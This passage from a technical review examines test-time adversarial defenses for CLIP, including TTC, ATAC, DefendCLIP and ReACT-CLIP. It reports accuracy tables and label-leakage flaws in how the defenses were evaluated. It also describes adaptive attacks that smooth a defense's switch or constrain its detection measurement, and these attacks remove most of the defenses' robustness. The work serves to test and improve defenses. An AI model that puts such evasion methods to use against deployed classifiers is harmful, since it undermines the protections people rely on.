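| PGD toward a chosen wrong label | 0.21 | 35.44 | 18.02 |

Stopping early makes *a* small, which leaves little for the defense to reverse, and the copies' movements may be too scattered to trigger the correction. The attack without a label moves the embedding a long way, but reversing that movement doesn't lead specifically to the true class. A targeted attack moves the embedding toward one wrong class, so reversing it leads away from that class but not specifically toward the right one.

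Su and Balogh wrote that robust accuracy no longer exceeded clean accuracy under these weaker forms of supervision. This is true of the averages, but on DTD, a texture dataset, robust accuracy under the attack that stops early was still higher than clean accuracy (49.73% versus 38.46%).

None of these attacks uses any knowledge of ATAC, but one that aims for a particular wrong answer would reduce the defense's accuracy from 81% to 35%. That would still be a large improvement on undefended CLIP, but the headline figure depends heavily on the choice of attack.

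#### Attacks designed for ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC with full knowledge of how it works. ATAC either corrects an image or leaves it unchanged, and this hard switch gives no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a steep but smooth function during the attack. One attack tried to fool CLIP while keeping the copies' movements too scattered to trigger the correction. The other triggered the correction and searched for an image that CLIP would misclassify afterward. They tested TTC in similar ways, approximating its counterattack with a single gradient step.

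The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on a partly different group of six datasets at 4/255.

| Defense | PGD on CLIP alone | Avoiding the correction | Attacking through the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46 | 2.78 | 1.28 |
| ATAC | 76.67 | 24.25 | 7.21 |

Attacking through the correction removed more than 90% of each defense's accuracy. The comparison isn't exact for TTC, because the attack algorithm lists a counterattack budget of 2/255, while the main experiments used 4/255.

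Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining 7.21% as nontrivial robustness, but the attack took only ten steps, and a longer one might well reduce that figure further. They also count the attack's running time in ATAC's favor: it took 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC. Such a short delay is unlikely to deter an attacker.

The attack that tried to avoid the correction worked less well, probably because it was still untargeted. Pushing an image away from its true label tends to move the copies in the same direction, which triggers ATAC. A targeted version would reduce this conflict, but Su and Balogh did not report one.

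Xing and colleagues had expected attacks of this kind. In the paper that introduced TTC, they cited the 2022 re-test by Croce and colleagues and described an attack whose objective included an approximate counterattack, but they reported no results for that attack.

### Noise-anchored correction and label leakage

Another group of defenses uses random noise instead of flips and rotations. They average the embeddings of several noisy copies to get an "anchor", then move the image's own embedding toward the anchor and usually past it:

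$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x) + \alpha\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x+\sigma\eta_i) - f(x)\Big)$$

Here each η_i is random noise, σ sets its strength and *M* is the number of copies. An earlier method called AOM applies this correction to every image. Brahma and Biswas (2026), in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, added a test to decide when to apply it. Their defense, DefendCLIP, measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise (*d*_low) and under stronger noise (*d*_high), and computes

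$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

Attacked images tend to have a high *r*, because they move relatively little under weak noise and much more under strong noise. DefendCLIP corrects an image if *r* is above 0.35, always with σ = 0.1 and α = 1.2.

Malik and colleagues found that larger attacks need a larger σ, so their defense, ReACT-CLIP, sets σ to 0.03 + 0.042*r* for each image. It decides whether to correct an image by adding *r* to a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly altered. ReACT-CLIP runs the image encoder 14 times per image, one more than DefendCLIP, and computes no gradients.

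#### Counting images that were already wrong

Malik and colleagues also studied how earlier tests had inflated the results of such defenses through what they call label leakage. Those tests attacked every image, including those CLIP already misclassified. The untargeted attack pushes these images away from their true labels too, and the defense's correction can then carry them past their starting points and into the correct class. The tests counted these as restored correct answers, even though CLIP had misclassified the original images.

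CLIP misclassifies about a third of the more than 140,000 clean images in the 12 test sets. At the worst settings, attacking these misclassified images and then applying the correction gave about two thirds of them the right label. Applying the correction without an attack fixed almost none, so the information about the label must have come from the attack.

With strong corrections, measured accuracy under attack reached 73.5% at 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, higher than CLIP's 66.5% on clean images. Accuracy under attack passed the clean score once α exceeded about 1.4 or 1.5 and kept rising with α, so a developer who tuned the defense on this measure would choose the largest α tested.

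Leakage had less effect on DefendCLIP's published setting of α = 1.2, raising its score by 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. In the simplified calculation above, an α of 1.2 overshoots only if noise undoes more than five sixths of the attack, which is consistent with the smaller effect.

Malik and colleagues therefore attack only the images that CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others to the defense unchanged. AutoAttack also skips misclassified images, and under it ATAC averaged 60.23% on six datasets at 4/255, close to CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.76%. The table gives Malik and colleagues' results for several defenses under ten-step PGD, averaged over 12 datasets. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) introduced MAC, a successor to TTC that uses several altered views of an image to guide the counterattack.

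| Defense | Clean images | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
| DefendCLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

ReACT-CLIP was far ahead at the larger budgets. Malik and colleagues calibrated it on attacked images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test sets, which gives it a slight advantage here, but this would hardly change the average over all 12.

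The defense's nearly constant accuracy across attack budgets is a bigger concern. Under a 100-step attack on nine of the datasets, accuracy even rose with the budget, from 58.99% at 1/255 to 64.25% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower score at 1/255 to weak attacks being harder to detect, so the defense leaves some of them uncorrected. But an attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller perturbations, so the true accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than 58.99%, and the attack that measured 64.25% missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further.

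Leaving out misclassified images removes only the most obvious part of the problem, because the attack also points away from the true label on correctly classified images, and the correction can reverse it in the same way. Counting such an image as defended is fair if attackers will use untargeted PGD, but the score may be much lower if they use an attack that is harder to reverse, as Su and Balogh did with ATAC.

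Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP with 10-step and 100-step PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. All four attacks targeted CLIP alone, and none accounted for ReACT-CLIP's noise, its anchor or its decision to correct. The results therefore don't show how ReACT-CLIP would perform against an attacker who knows how the defense works.

### The assumption that attacked images look different

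The 2026 ICML paper *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* re-tested six recent CLIP defenses whose developers had all claimed state-of-the-art results. It found that the defenses "fail under basic adaptive attacks" and that the developers had substantially overestimated their robustness.

The paper traces the failures to an assumption that all six share. Each defense takes some measurement of the incoming image that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked inputs. The defense uses this measurement to decide whether to keep CLIP's prediction or change it. An attacker who knows about the measurement can include it in the attack:

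$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \in C$$

Here *m* is the measurement and *C* is the range of values the defense treats as clean. If the attacker finds such a perturbation, the defense leaves the image unchanged and CLIP still gives the wrong answer.

The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD ("Manipulating Assumed Difference"), applies this principle by producing a wider range of attacked images, so that they no longer fit the pattern the defense relies on. It saves computation because it doesn't need the full gradient through the defense, and testers can combine it with existing attacks to make them stronger. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various defenses.

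Most of the defenses described here assume that attacked images respond to small changes differently from clean ones. TTC relies on attacked images being unusually stable under weak noise, ATAC on their copies moving in similar directions, and DefendCLIP and ReACT-CLIP on the difference between their responses to weak and strong noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) proposes measuring movement under strong noise alone, where attacked images move more than clean ones. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks by padding the image, then adapts to the images it flags.

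These measurements can work very well when the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection. In one such test, ReACT-CLIP's rule recognized 99.76% of attacked images at 4/255 and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean ones. Most of the original tests of AID-Purifier also used attacks of this kind.

Both the detector and the correction have to withstand an informed attack, so a measurement that attackers couldn't manipulate would not be enough on its own. The more effective attack on ATAC let the defense detect the image and apply its correction, and relied on the corrected embedding being wrong.

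Newer defenses still rely on detection. *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) measures how well its defense separates attacked from clean images on 16 datasets. It reports that the defense raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 60.7% on ImageNet, about the same as R-TPT's 60.0%. On CIFAR-10, the defense reached 53.7%, compared with 82.1% for R-TPT.

In the same table, the anti-adversary layer raises CLIP's score on CIFAR-10 from 1.1% to 78.5%, although it only reinforces the label a model already prefers. Many of the attacked images had therefore probably only just crossed the decision boundary, as in the transfer tests of DENT. If so, other defenses' high scores in that test are also weak evidence of robustness.

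### What changed since 2022

Much of this repeats the earlier history of test-time defenses. Developers again attacked the static model, then applied the defense to the resulting images. Again, some scores rose when the attack should have done more damage, and detection signals were less reliable once attackers could manipulate them. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) concedes that existing test-time defenses "remain susceptible to attacks designed to circumvent their mechanisms", but its own method is another counterattack, designed to search in more varied directions than TTC.

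But the claims are more carefully limited than in 2021, when several developers said their defenses could withstand an attacker who knew about them. Most developers of CLIP defenses say openly that they assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, so a successful adaptive attack shows how narrow the protection is without contradicting their results. Su and Balogh also deserve credit because their paper introducing ATAC includes the attacks that removed most of its gain.

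The static model here is also much weaker than the robust classifiers used in five of the defenses re-tested in 2022, so even a little real robustness would be an improvement, as it was with ADP.

Xing and colleagues added TTC to CLIP models that had already been adversarially fine-tuned. At 1/255, accuracy rose by 2.52 and 2.05 points for two of them and by 13.85 points for the third, which had been the least robust. The attacks were again not designed to counter TTC, so the gains may disappear under an adaptive attack, as similar gains did in 2022.

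Developers who want a more robust CLIP also have no static model as good as those available for CIFAR-10. On the six datasets used for the adaptive attacks, the best fine-tuned model in Su and Balogh's tests averaged 7.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, which is already a full-knowledge attack on a static model. ATAC kept about the same accuracy, 7.2%, under the attack designed for it, and averaged 57% on clean images, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned model.
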